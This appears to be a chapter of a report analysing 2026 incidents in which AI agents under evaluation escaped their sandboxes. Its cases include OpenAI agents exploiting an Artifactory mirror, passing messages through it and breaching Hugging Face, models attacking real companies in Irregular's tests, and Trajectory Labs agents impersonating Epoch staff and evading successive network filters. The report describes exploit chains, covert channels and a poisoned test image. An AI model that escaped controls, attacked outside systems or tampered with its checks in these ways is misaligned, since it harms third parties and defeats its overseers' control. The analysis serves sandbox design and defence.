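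OpenAI accepts this risk because Codex is meant to work in the developer's existing environment. Moving the agent to a separate container would reduce it, but developers would have to recreate their tools and settings there. Where the sandbox allows harmful actions, OpenAI relies on the model's training to make it act as the user intended.

That defence is less useful when a laboratory is testing whether the model's training has worked, or how much damage the model could do without it. The vendors' arguments that the attacks are difficult are also weaker in an evaluation. Google assumed that an attacker would need to trick a user, and Anthropic assumed that Cowork's attacker would first need to get code onto the computer. An agent under test already runs code, and it may look for a way out without instructions from an outside attacker.

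Most evaluations don't run a code editor next to the agent, so Pillar's specific attacks would not apply to them. But a scoring program outside the sandbox may open the agent's files or run software the agent wrote. If the scorer runs that software with more access than the agent had, the agent can get code out of the sandbox by submitting its work.

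## OpenAI's package mirror, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI reached the internet through an internal package mirror and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their containers had no direct internet connection. One agent took over the virtual machine around its container, but OpenAI's outbound controls still blocked its connection. It then got out through the mirror. According to a detailed account OpenAI published on 26 August, agents had been misusing the mirror since the spring, and staff had noticed some of the misuse.

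### What the containers could reach

OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. It controlled network access separately, and the rules varied with the work. OpenAI intended some runs to have no internet access, while others needed packages or web pages.

OpenAI supplied packages through a mirror running JFrog's Artifactory software on OpenAI's own systems. The mirror reduced outside access and made installation more reliable. For some runs, OpenAI added WebCache, a service that retrieved web content under central rules.

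Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. OpenAI had issued it so that agents could install packages, but it also let them store files. An agent in one run could therefore leave a file on the server for an agent in another, and the login alone would not identify the run that wrote it.

### May: notes between agents and a first way out

On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access and could not reach the files. After a long search for alternatives, it attempted an SSRF attack on Artifactory to get them. The attempt failed but left a stray file on the server. OpenAI's timeline dates the first file of this kind to 20 April.

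On 12 May an agent in another training run lacked a protein database file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one and began writing their own. They did this without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credential already allowed it. Over the following weeks the notes grew into a message board.

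By 26 May agents had a working SSRF attack, which they had developed partly with information from the board. The attack made Artifactory send requests to outside addresses that the agents chose and pass the responses back to the agents. This was the transitive path described in the first section, and a flaw in the mirror let the agents control its second step.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated run gained more access through WebCache than intended. They found six Hugging Face access tokens that people had exposed on the public internet. They used these to create a repository on Hugging Face and then a small proxy program, which ran on Hugging Face's servers. Five minutes after deploying the proxy, they sent a Google search through it. OpenAI mentions no flaw in WebCache itself. The service was meant to retrieve content, but it also passed on requests that made changes on Hugging Face's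 website.

Around this time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued. On 12 June agents made Artifactory send a request to its own loopback address, the kind of address shill's proxy had listened on. The response contained only Artifactory's version information, but it showed that the agents could make the server send requests to itself as well as to outside hosts.

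### June: from package user to administrator

Artifactory uses access tokens, which list their holder's rights. The server signs each token with a secret key, and a valid signature is supposed to prove that nobody has altered those rights. Access tokens expire, so the server also issues refresh tokens, which a program can use to get a new access token without logging in again.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym evaluation found an error in an old interface for refreshing tokens. They used the shared credential to get a genuine refresh token and submitted it with a forged access token that listed administrator rights. The forged token's signature was invalid, so the server should have rejected it. Instead the server issued a new token with administrator rights and a valid signature.

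The server had copied the rights from the old token without verifying it, then signed them with its own key. This made the server a confused deputy, and the agents never needed to steal the key. The server could have avoided the error by looking up the account's rights in its own records instead.

The agents created two administrator accounts and installed plugins, which are scripts that extend Artifactory. On 29 June they began using the plugins to run commands on the server. This let them use the mirror's connections and stored credentials directly, whereas SSRF had only let them choose where the mirror sent its requests.

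### The alert of 27 June and the rebuilt server

On 27 June a security monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning its research network for open services. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

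The agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable late on 4 July. The next day responders found the unauthorised account, repositories and plugins, and concluded that someone had administrator-level control. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the token flaw to JFrog that day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise the message board's significance.

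At midday on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the server started, an agent reached the Chromium project's public bug tracker.

| Repair of 5–6 July | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped giving new runs the shared credential | Agents obtained access tokens for anonymous users, valid for a year |
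| OpenAI blocked the faulty token paths | Agents failed to regain administrator rights until 13 July, when they used a different flaw |
| OpenAI restricted the types of request agents could send | Agents found requests that still reached the internet, and wrote messages in folder names |

The second repair worked for a week. The first and third each blocked one way of using a capability but left others open. Agents could still get Artifactory to fetch things from outside, because that is what a package mirror does, and they could still leave traces on it that other agents could read.

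### Root on the virtual machine

On 9 July an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root access in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. Later that night a second agent independently did the same. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, but it got past them by exploiting certain Artifactory endpoints, which are addresses where the server accepts particular kinds of request.

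Root access in a virtual machine gives an agent control over everything that machine enforces, including the isolation of containers and any firewall rules inside it. SAP's filter would have failed at this point because it depended on rules inside the customer's own pod. OpenAI's controls kept working after the agent gained root access, so they were probably enforced outside the virtual machine.

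That next layer had to let the agent reach the mirror because runs needed packages. At the network level, the agent's last step appeared as permitted connections to an internal server, followed by connections from that server to the internet.

The takeover of the virtual machine may not have contributed to the escape. Other agents had reached the internet a day earlier, and OpenAI does not say that they took over a virtual machine. If agents could get out from an ordinary container, a stronger virtual machine would have prevented two serious break-ins but left the route to the internet open. OpenAI did not explain how the agents gained root, so outsiders cannot judge how difficult that step was.

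On the same day, agents began to relay requests through Artifactory on a larger scale. They combined it with public internet services, including one that takes screenshots of web pages. A request could pass through several machines, each performing its normal function for any requester.

### A substituted container image

From 9 July, one run also tried to change the test itself. Artifactory stored packages and container images, including images for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. In an exploitation task, the image determines which software the target runs.

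The agents first published their own image in a user's account at an outside storage company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had found that user's credentials exposed on the internet. They then sent Artifactory a request that two parts of the server parsed differently. As a result, one part fetched the agents' image and the other stored it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. Claude Code's proxy had a similar weakness, since its filter and the operating system parsed the same host name differently.

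If OpenAI's systems had then created or restarted a target container, they could have run the agents' image automatically. That would have given the agent full control of the machine it was supposed to break into, and it could have completed its task without exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI confirmed that the false image was in the cache but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run it.

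This flaw is CVE-2026-66384. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives it a severity score of 5.3 out of 10 and credits Kostya Kortchinsky of OpenAI with discovering it. The score is moderate because an attacker needs a login and particular conditions, and can alter data but not read it. The effect on an evaluation could be worse than the score suggests, because anyone who controls the images can change what the test measures.

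The US cybersecurity agency CISA has added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, according to stack.watch's *Auth Write Outside Docker Cache Path in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) gives the date 27 August, apparently for this listing. OpenAI's agents had already exploited the flaw in July, so the listing is not evidence that other attackers have done so.

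### The breach of Hugging Face

Agents in several runs had internet access and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's processing servers first disclose their settings and then run the agents' commands. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of these servers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous AI attacker, but Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, after its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files.

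### Control of the mirror again, 13 to 19 July

On 13 July agents took over the rebuilt Artifactory server through its support for packages in the Ruby programming language. To process such a package, the server deserialised stored data, which means it turned the data back into program objects. Data from an untrusted source can describe objects that make the program run an attacker's code as it builds them. Artifactory rebuilt objects nested inside a package before checking that this was safe.

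The agents got Artifactory to fetch and cache a package they had prepared, then triggered the flaw. Once they could run code on the server, they copied the key it used to sign administrator tokens. With the key they could sign forged tokens themselves, rather than trick the server into signing one as they had in June.

Six days later, agents based on a different internal model found the key material and code for forging tokens in the mirror's cache. Earlier agents had left both where anyone could read them without logging in. The new agents used the stolen key, which still worked, to make a new administrator token. Artifactory accepted it, so they did not need a hidden program on the server.

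Also on 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape one of Artifactory's containers and gain root access to the machine running it. Agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud systems and used them to read 956 stored secrets. They created load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic, and this may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. This activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, but it set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the whole incident.

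Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs that afternoon. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

### Shared storage as a channel between runs

OpenAI's containers separated the runs from one another, but the runs shared a package mirror that retained changes they made. A package mirror has to keep data between requests, or it would fetch every package again for each client. If one client can change that data and another can see the change, the two can communicate, even if the change isn't a file. After the rebuild, agents created folders and used the folder names as messages. They later developed conventions for addressing one another and sharing tools.

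OpenAI deliberately issued an upload credential to many runs, and agents went on exchanging messages after OpenAI had withdrawn it from new runs. JFrog's blog post *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) draws the lesson that "even an upload credential left behind" can give agents a shared memory, but "left behind" makes the credential sound like an oversight.

The board made each agent more likely to escape, because agents could use what others had found. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. If the agents are isolated, about one would be expected to escape. If they can share discoveries, there is a 70% chance (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰) that at least one finds a way out, after which all the others can use it. The agents did pass SSRF techniques, stolen credentials and attack tools to one another through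 the board.

The mirror also carried information from one evaluation to later ones. An agent that posted credentials on 10 July made them available to evaluations that had not yet begun, and the signing key stayed in the cache until a different model found it. Deleting a container at the end of a run does not remove what the run stored elsewhere. Because agents can use what earlier runs left behind, the scores of such runs no longer measure what one agent can do alone.

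*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has the best figures for the number of agents. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had to rely on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, for much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts.

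Their inquiry covered little of what happened to the mirror. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free in the analysis, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The account of how Artifactory failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which says that the security company CrowdStrike validated key findings and that JFrog reproduced the flaws.

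### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents turned to the mirror mostly when they could not complete their tasks as intended. In May, they lacked files the tasks required. In the ExploitGym runs, some tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' board.

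A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. Difficult tasks also keep agents busy for longer, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. Under either explanation, evaluations of maximum ability are a concern because they use hard tasks and large budgets, the conditions in which these agents searched their surroundings most thoroughly.

Training had probably strengthened the habit. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Some of that training took place during the weeks when agents had the board and unauthorised internet access. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks more often as the run went on. This probing sometimes earned them a reward. A broken link in a training task had therefore become a security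 problem, because it gave agents a reason to look for another way to get the file.

In tests after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and tools of its commercial coding product instead of the sparse ones it used for research. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. This result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI's own tests. Laboratories also can't use this approach when they want to know how a model behaves without such instructions.

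### How many flaws JFrog fixed

Reported counts of Artifactory flaws differ because they cover different things. The news site BleepingComputer counted eight flaws that JFrog fixed in version 7.161.15 and credited to OpenAI, according to ToolsLib (2026). JFrog's list of advisories has many more.

| Published in 2026 | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| 27 July | 13 |
| 12 August | 25 |
| 25 August | 4 |
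| 28 August | 1 |
| Total | 43 |

Four of the thirteen July flaws did not affect the 7.161 series. That leaves nine, one more than BleepingComputer counted. The extra one may be a flaw that JFrog did not credit to OpenAI.

Only a few of the 43 are known to have played a part in the incident. OpenAI identifies only one of them by number, CVE-2026-66384, and the other matches below are based on JFrog's descriptions.

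| First known use | Type of flaw | What the agents gained | Entry in JFrog's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | SSRF | Internet access | Several entries fit |
| 26 June | Failure to check a token's signature | Administrator rights | CVE-2026-65616 fits |
| 8 July | Flaw in certain endpoints | Internet access after the rebuild | Unidentified |
| 9 July | Conflicting readings of an image request | A false image in the cache | CVE-2026-66384 |
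| 13 July | Unsafe deserialisation | Control of the server and its signing key | CVE-2026-65617 fits |

The two routes to the internet may have used the same flaw or different ones, so the table represents at least four flaws. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026) describes one candidate, which let a user with permission only to read certain packages make Artifactory request unintended addresses and return the response. Its severity score is 6.5 (medium). Nothing public connects it to the incident, but it shows that an attacker may need only limited read access to use a mirror as a relay.

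People appear to have found most of the other flaws while reviewing the product. After the incident, OpenAI used its own models to search its important infrastructure for vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE-2026-69105* (2026) credits Kortchinsky with another August flaw that could place untrusted packages in the cache, which OpenAI's report does not name. Kortchinsky also received the credit for the image flaw, so a credit to OpenAI does not show whether its agents had used a flaw or its staff found it later.

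Other researchers also found flaws. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-69106* (2026) credits Uri Katz of Oligo Security with finding a similar cache flaw, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-68756* (2026) credits Ben Morris, working with Anthropic and its model Claude, with finding another deserialisation flaw. As with Chrome's graphics fixes, the number of flaws found partly reflects how many people were looking for them.

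The last flaw on the list was the most serious, and nothing connects it to OpenAI's agents. CVE-2026-82329, which JFrog published on 28 August, could let anyone able to reach an Artifactory server become its administrator without logging in. It worked under the default configuration and had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company watchTowr saw attacks within days. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

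Customers who had promptly installed the July and August fixes were still exposed, because every 7.161 release before 7.161.20 contained the flaw. The July release also did not fix the image flaw, which OpenAI's agents had used before that release came out. JFrog first fixed the image flaw in the 7.161 series with version 7.161.16.

### An unforeseeable zero-day or a badly built sandbox

JFrog presents the incident as a case of zero-day exploitation. Nobody had published the flaws when the agents first exploited them, so OpenAI could not have installed a patch. JFrog puts the computing time behind the chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, far more than most attackers could devote to one package server. OpenAI's other barriers were partly effective. The outbound controls blocked direct connections even from an agent with root access in its virtual machine.

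On this view the main defence is to repair flaws quickly. JFrog says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event". How impressive that is depends on which event JFrog means. Agents had used SSRF to reach the internet on 26 May, and after OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, agents exploited it again within two days. The flaws were in JFrog's product, so the company also has an interest in drawing attention to how quickly it repaired them.

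OpenAI's own report supports a reading less favourable to the company, that the flaws in Artifactory were only the last part of the problem. Many runs shared a credential with write access and storage that persisted after they ended. The mirror could connect to addresses unrelated to packages, and once an agent controlled the mirror's requests, nothing downstream blocked them. OpenAI could have recognised each of these weaknesses without knowing of any flaw in Artifactory.

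Parts of the mirror were also open to users who had not logged in. According to ToolsLib's summary of JFrog's release notes, several of the July flaws could be combined into a critical attack when anonymous access was on. That setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. OpenAI did not say whether it had turned the setting on. The agents read the cache anonymously, which suggests that it had, although another flaw on JFrog's list could let users get anonymous tokens even with the setting off.

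The types of flaw were also familiar. JFrog's list includes an unsafe deserialisation flaw in Artifactory from 2022 and two flaws from 2024, one that could give ordinary users administrator rights and another that could poison the cache. A designer who read that list had good reason to expect more flaws of the same kinds, though nobody could have predicted the specific ones in 2026.

The argument that the sandbox was badly built gets stronger with each date. In early May, OpenAI could reasonably have regarded a package mirror as a modest risk, and many organisations rely on the same arrangement. By the end of the month, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the mirror to move through the network, and they let the run continue. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations with the same mirror product,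 two days after finding that agents had taken it over. By then another escape through the mirror was foreseeable, even though the next flaw was unknown.

Tighter limits on the mirror's own connections would have helped but might not have been enough, because the mirror had to reach public registries, some of which accept uploads from anyone. The agents used Hugging Face and Organization 1 to store files and pass instructions, so a single permitted site with user accounts could have given them a slower channel to the outside.

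OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. No outside investigator has checked that estimate. An alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run, which they did not do on 27 June.

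## Evaluations that reached the internet without a break-in to a supporting service

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a package mirror before they could attack Hugging Face. In other evaluations in 2026, AI models attacked real companies and websites without first breaking into any supporting service. Some models had an internet connection that the laboratory believed was closed, and others bypassed restrictions that covered only some of the routes to the internet.

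### An open connection in Irregular's tests

Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, runs cyber evaluations for AI laboratories. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. In September the public learned that a Google model had done the same.

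Anthropic has published the most detail about such cases. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for any in which its model, Claude, had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, each involving a different outside organisation. All three began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine to retrieve a flag.

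According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines it used had a live connection. Nothing was blocking its traffic, so Claude didn't need a zero-day, a forged token or a badly written proxy rule to reach the internet.

Anthropic explains the open connection as a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and also as a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. A misconfiguration would mean that the network differed from what both companies intended, whereas if they misunderstood each other, they had different assumptions about the network and one of them may have known it was open. Irregular's statement, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, confirms that internet access "was enabled in the environment".

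### How the connection went unnoticed for months

Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. In August, while collecting records for an outside review by METR, it found transcripts that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, so at least one of Irregular's environments was open to the internet about six months before Anthropic noticed.

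Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

An open connection is easy to miss because it doesn't stop an evaluation from working. Irregular says that the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person checking a sample of results would probably have seen nothing wrong. When Anthropic published its report, it had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

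Anthropic acknowledges that the companies could have found the problem by testing every internet path before the evaluations began, or by monitoring the logs while they ran. Neither measure required knowledge of new software flaws.

### A fictional company with a real domain

In one exercise, Irregular invented a company for the model to attack, but the company's name matched a real internet domain. Irregular says it normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but it missed this one because the domain was not widely known.

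Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company in four runs of such an exercise. It found the real company online and attacked it instead. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

An OpenAI model made a similar mistake. Hexnode, a software company that summarised OpenAI's disclosure, reports that a configuration error had left the internet reachable and that the exercise shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic vulnerability in the live website, then found and used credentials associated with the site. Irregular paused its evaluations and notified those affected. The descriptions are similar enough that both laboratories may have used the same exercise.

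Irregular points out that the model received the internal addresses where it would find its target, and that nobody told it to attack the real domain. Anthropic points out that the prompts didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. Both statements can be true, since giving a model the right address doesn't forbid it to try others. But neither the addresses nor a clearer prompt would have cut off the model's internet access.

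### What the models did on finding real systems

| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it did | Response to signs that the system was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It was unable to abort its task | Broke into third-party systems | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company shared its target's name | Took credentials and data, deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
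| Mythos 5 | Setup instructions in the exercise named a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | It could not reach its intended target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually stopped |

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account, and it tried several ways to get money for a phone number to sign up for one before finding a free email provider. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

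Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates, although the certificates were genuine.

In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed their targets were part of the exercise. It has since withdrawn much of that argument and now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote in its reasoning.

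The change followed experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through a recorded run and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had stopped on its own in the original run but continued in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

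These results weaken Anthropic's earlier suggestion that a prompt defining the scope of the exercise would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such a prompt might well have worked for Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to think it would have worked for Mythos 5. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the PyPI incident, taking severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. However, they did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time.

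Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. The models' reasoning helps explain why they attacked real systems, but the models could reach those systems only because the network was open.

### What Google and Meta have disclosed

In May, during a test run by Irregular, Google's model Gemini guessed credentials and entered the websites of three real companies. Google made the incident public only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse.

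Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini thought the websites were part of the test and stopped in all three cases. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and the *Journal*, quotes her as saying "the model acted appropriately". Google called it "mistaken identity" and said it had not disclosed the episode because it did not consider it an example of misalignment.

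Gemini probably limited the harm by stopping, but it had already entered the sites. There is also reason to be cautious about Google's explanation, because Anthropic made a similar claim about what its models believed and revised it after looking more closely at the same transcripts.

Meta's incident is the least documented of the four. Like the other laboratories in Semafor's report, Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular said that it was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that no issues remained open. That description fits the evidence, since the models used an open internet connection, but the distinction made no difference to the organisations they attacked. Irregular also has a commercial interest in that description, because its customers pay it for safe testing environments.

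### Internet access that the testers had allowed

In separate tests, the UK's AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off the providers' cyber classifiers. ComplexDiscovery reports that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 actions that the institute had not authorized. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence people who maintain open-source software. The attempts failed, and the institute found that no harm resulted and that no agent escaped its sandbox.

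The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says that Mythos 5 tried to put malware into a code repository on GitHub, a website where developers share software. Anthropic reviewed the case and found the model very hard to divert from the attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real developers.

AISI said that its design choices had contributed to some degree. It told GitHub about the activity and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind. The institute already knew that the network was open, so better knowledge of the connection would not have prevented these actions. Closing the connection, or limiting which sites the agents could change, would have done more to prevent them.

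### A name-lookup filter in an OpenAI training run

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on DNS lookups and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). An agent that can reach even one chatbot can send information out in its questions and receive information in the answers.

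A DNS filter does not by itself stop a program from connecting to an IP address it already knows, asking a different resolver, or sending its request through a permitted service. A separate firewall has to block those routes. OpenAI's agent may have used one of these routes, in which case the filter would have worked as designed but covered too little. Or the agent may have found a fault in the filter, which would make the filter another supporting component with a bug.

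OpenAI stopped the training run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. This was a much broader response than in June, when staff let a run continue after an alert about its agents. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

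### Trajectory Labs and an impossible task

In October 2026 the AI safety company Trajectory Labs tested how agents behave when they cannot complete a task. It asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

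Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the safeguards built into Google's interface switched on. In the cyber evaluations, by contrast, laboratories had removed some safeguards on purpose. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* says the agents could visit Epoch's public website to look for answers. But Trajectory Labs had not asked Epoch for permission to run the test.

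On 20 October about 40 agents began searching the site for administrator credentials and FrontierMath's private evaluation logs. Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a hotline through which the agents could write to its staff. It also monitored a decoy interface, which received 36,411 requests in three hours. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that the agents sent 487 messages, sometimes posing as Epoch employees.

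Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened from the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. The two organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the website.

### Restrictions that failed one after another

Trajectory Labs redirected lookups of Epoch's domain to the copy. On 23 October some agents worked out that they were using a copy and looked for the original. Trajectory Labs added restrictions as the agents found ways around the earlier ones.

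| Restriction | How agents got round it |
|---|---|
| A DNS redirect from the real site to the copy | They connected to the real site's numeric address |
| A block on the address they had used | They found another address for the site |
| A proxy rule against direct connections to the site | One agent read public pages through an outside web-reading service |

Each restriction worked but left another route open. The redirect changed the result of a name lookup that the agents no longer needed. The block covered only one of the site's addresses. The proxy stopped direct connections to Epoch, but evidently still allowed connections to the web-reading service, which fetched Epoch's pages for anyone who requested them.

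The rules were also alike in listing what was forbidden and leaving much of the internet open. With an allowlist, an agent could have used the web-reading service only if the list included it. Trajectory Labs could have kept blocking more addresses and services, but nobody can list every website that will fetch a page for a visitor.

The agents also used a shared cache of software packages as a message board, as OpenAI's agents had done with their package mirror. One agent posted a method for getting past the restrictions on a deliberately vulnerable copy of the site, and another used that method to obtain credentials and complete its task. This board had far fewer users than OpenAI's, which suggests that agents can start sharing what they find without being so numerous.

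Epoch agreed to take part in further tests from 26 October, knowing that the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy interface and again impersonated staff. Trajectory Labs also ran agents in environments with no network, where a fake control appeared to be blocking the connection. The agents switched it off in all three complete runs. This could not give them internet access, but it shows that they would tamper with a barrier they could reach.

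### What outsiders have verified

Epoch AI confirms in its incident report, *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, that agents probed its site and impersonated its staff in three events. It says they accessed no private data. Epoch has not independently verified which models were involved, so only Trajectory Labs has identified Gemini, as GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* also notes.

Epoch could see the traffic that reached its website, but it is harder for an outsider to check what happened on Trajectory Labs' own machines, including the message board and the tests without a network. Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, while others report about 40 for the first day. The larger figure may cover several tests.

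It is hard to generalise from these tests to ordinary use because the agents were told never to give up. Trajectory Labs says it never told them to break into anything or impersonate anyone, but it deliberately gave them a goal they could not reach honestly. This limitation matters less for sandbox design, since evaluations of maximum ability put models under similar pressure.

Trajectory Labs has accepted that it should have obtained permission and used more protections. It suspended all its tests on 2 November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*, Trajectory Labs now recommends strictly isolated environments for such evaluations, even when they do not directly concern cybersecurity.

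### Open networks, incomplete filters and outside relays

None of these cases depended on a confirmed flaw in a proxy, driver or package server. They differ in what separated the agent from the internet, and so in how the people running the test could have found the gap.

| Case | Route to the outside |
|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models | Open network, by mistake |
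| Irregular's test of Gemini | Open network, though Google's public statements leave it unclear whether by mistake |
| AISI's tests, and Trajectory Labs' tests on 20 and 26 October | Open network, by choice |
| OpenAI's training run of 20 September | Incomplete filter, unless the filter itself had a fault |
| Trajectory Labs' redirect and blocked address, 23 October | Incomplete filter |
| Trajectory Labs' proxy, 23 October | Permitted third-party service that relays |

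An open network is the easiest of these to detect. One attempt to contact an outside address from inside the container would have exposed the mistake in Irregular's environments, if it was made in the same configuration the models used.

To find the gaps in a filter, a tester has to try routes that the filter was not built to handle. Looking up Epoch's domain name from inside Trajectory Labs' environment would have returned the address of the copy, so the redirect would have appeared to work. Only connecting to the real site's numeric address would have revealed the gap.

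Both of these tests can miss a relay, because direct connections to the forbidden site fail whether they use its domain name or its IP address. The open DNS lookups in Amazon's Bedrock service worked the same way, except that the relay was Amazon's own resolver. A company can restrict or remove a relay that it runs, but it can only block the connection to an outsider's web-reading service, which it doesn't control and may not know exists.

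## What the cases share and where they differ

In most of the cases so far, a program got out of a sandbox whose core was still working. The failed components did very different jobs, from looking up network names to imitating a floppy drive. The table compares eleven cases from 2013 to 2026.

| Component | Why it was needed | Its privileges | Kind of failure | Did the core fail too? | What the fix removed |
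|---|---|---|---|---|---|
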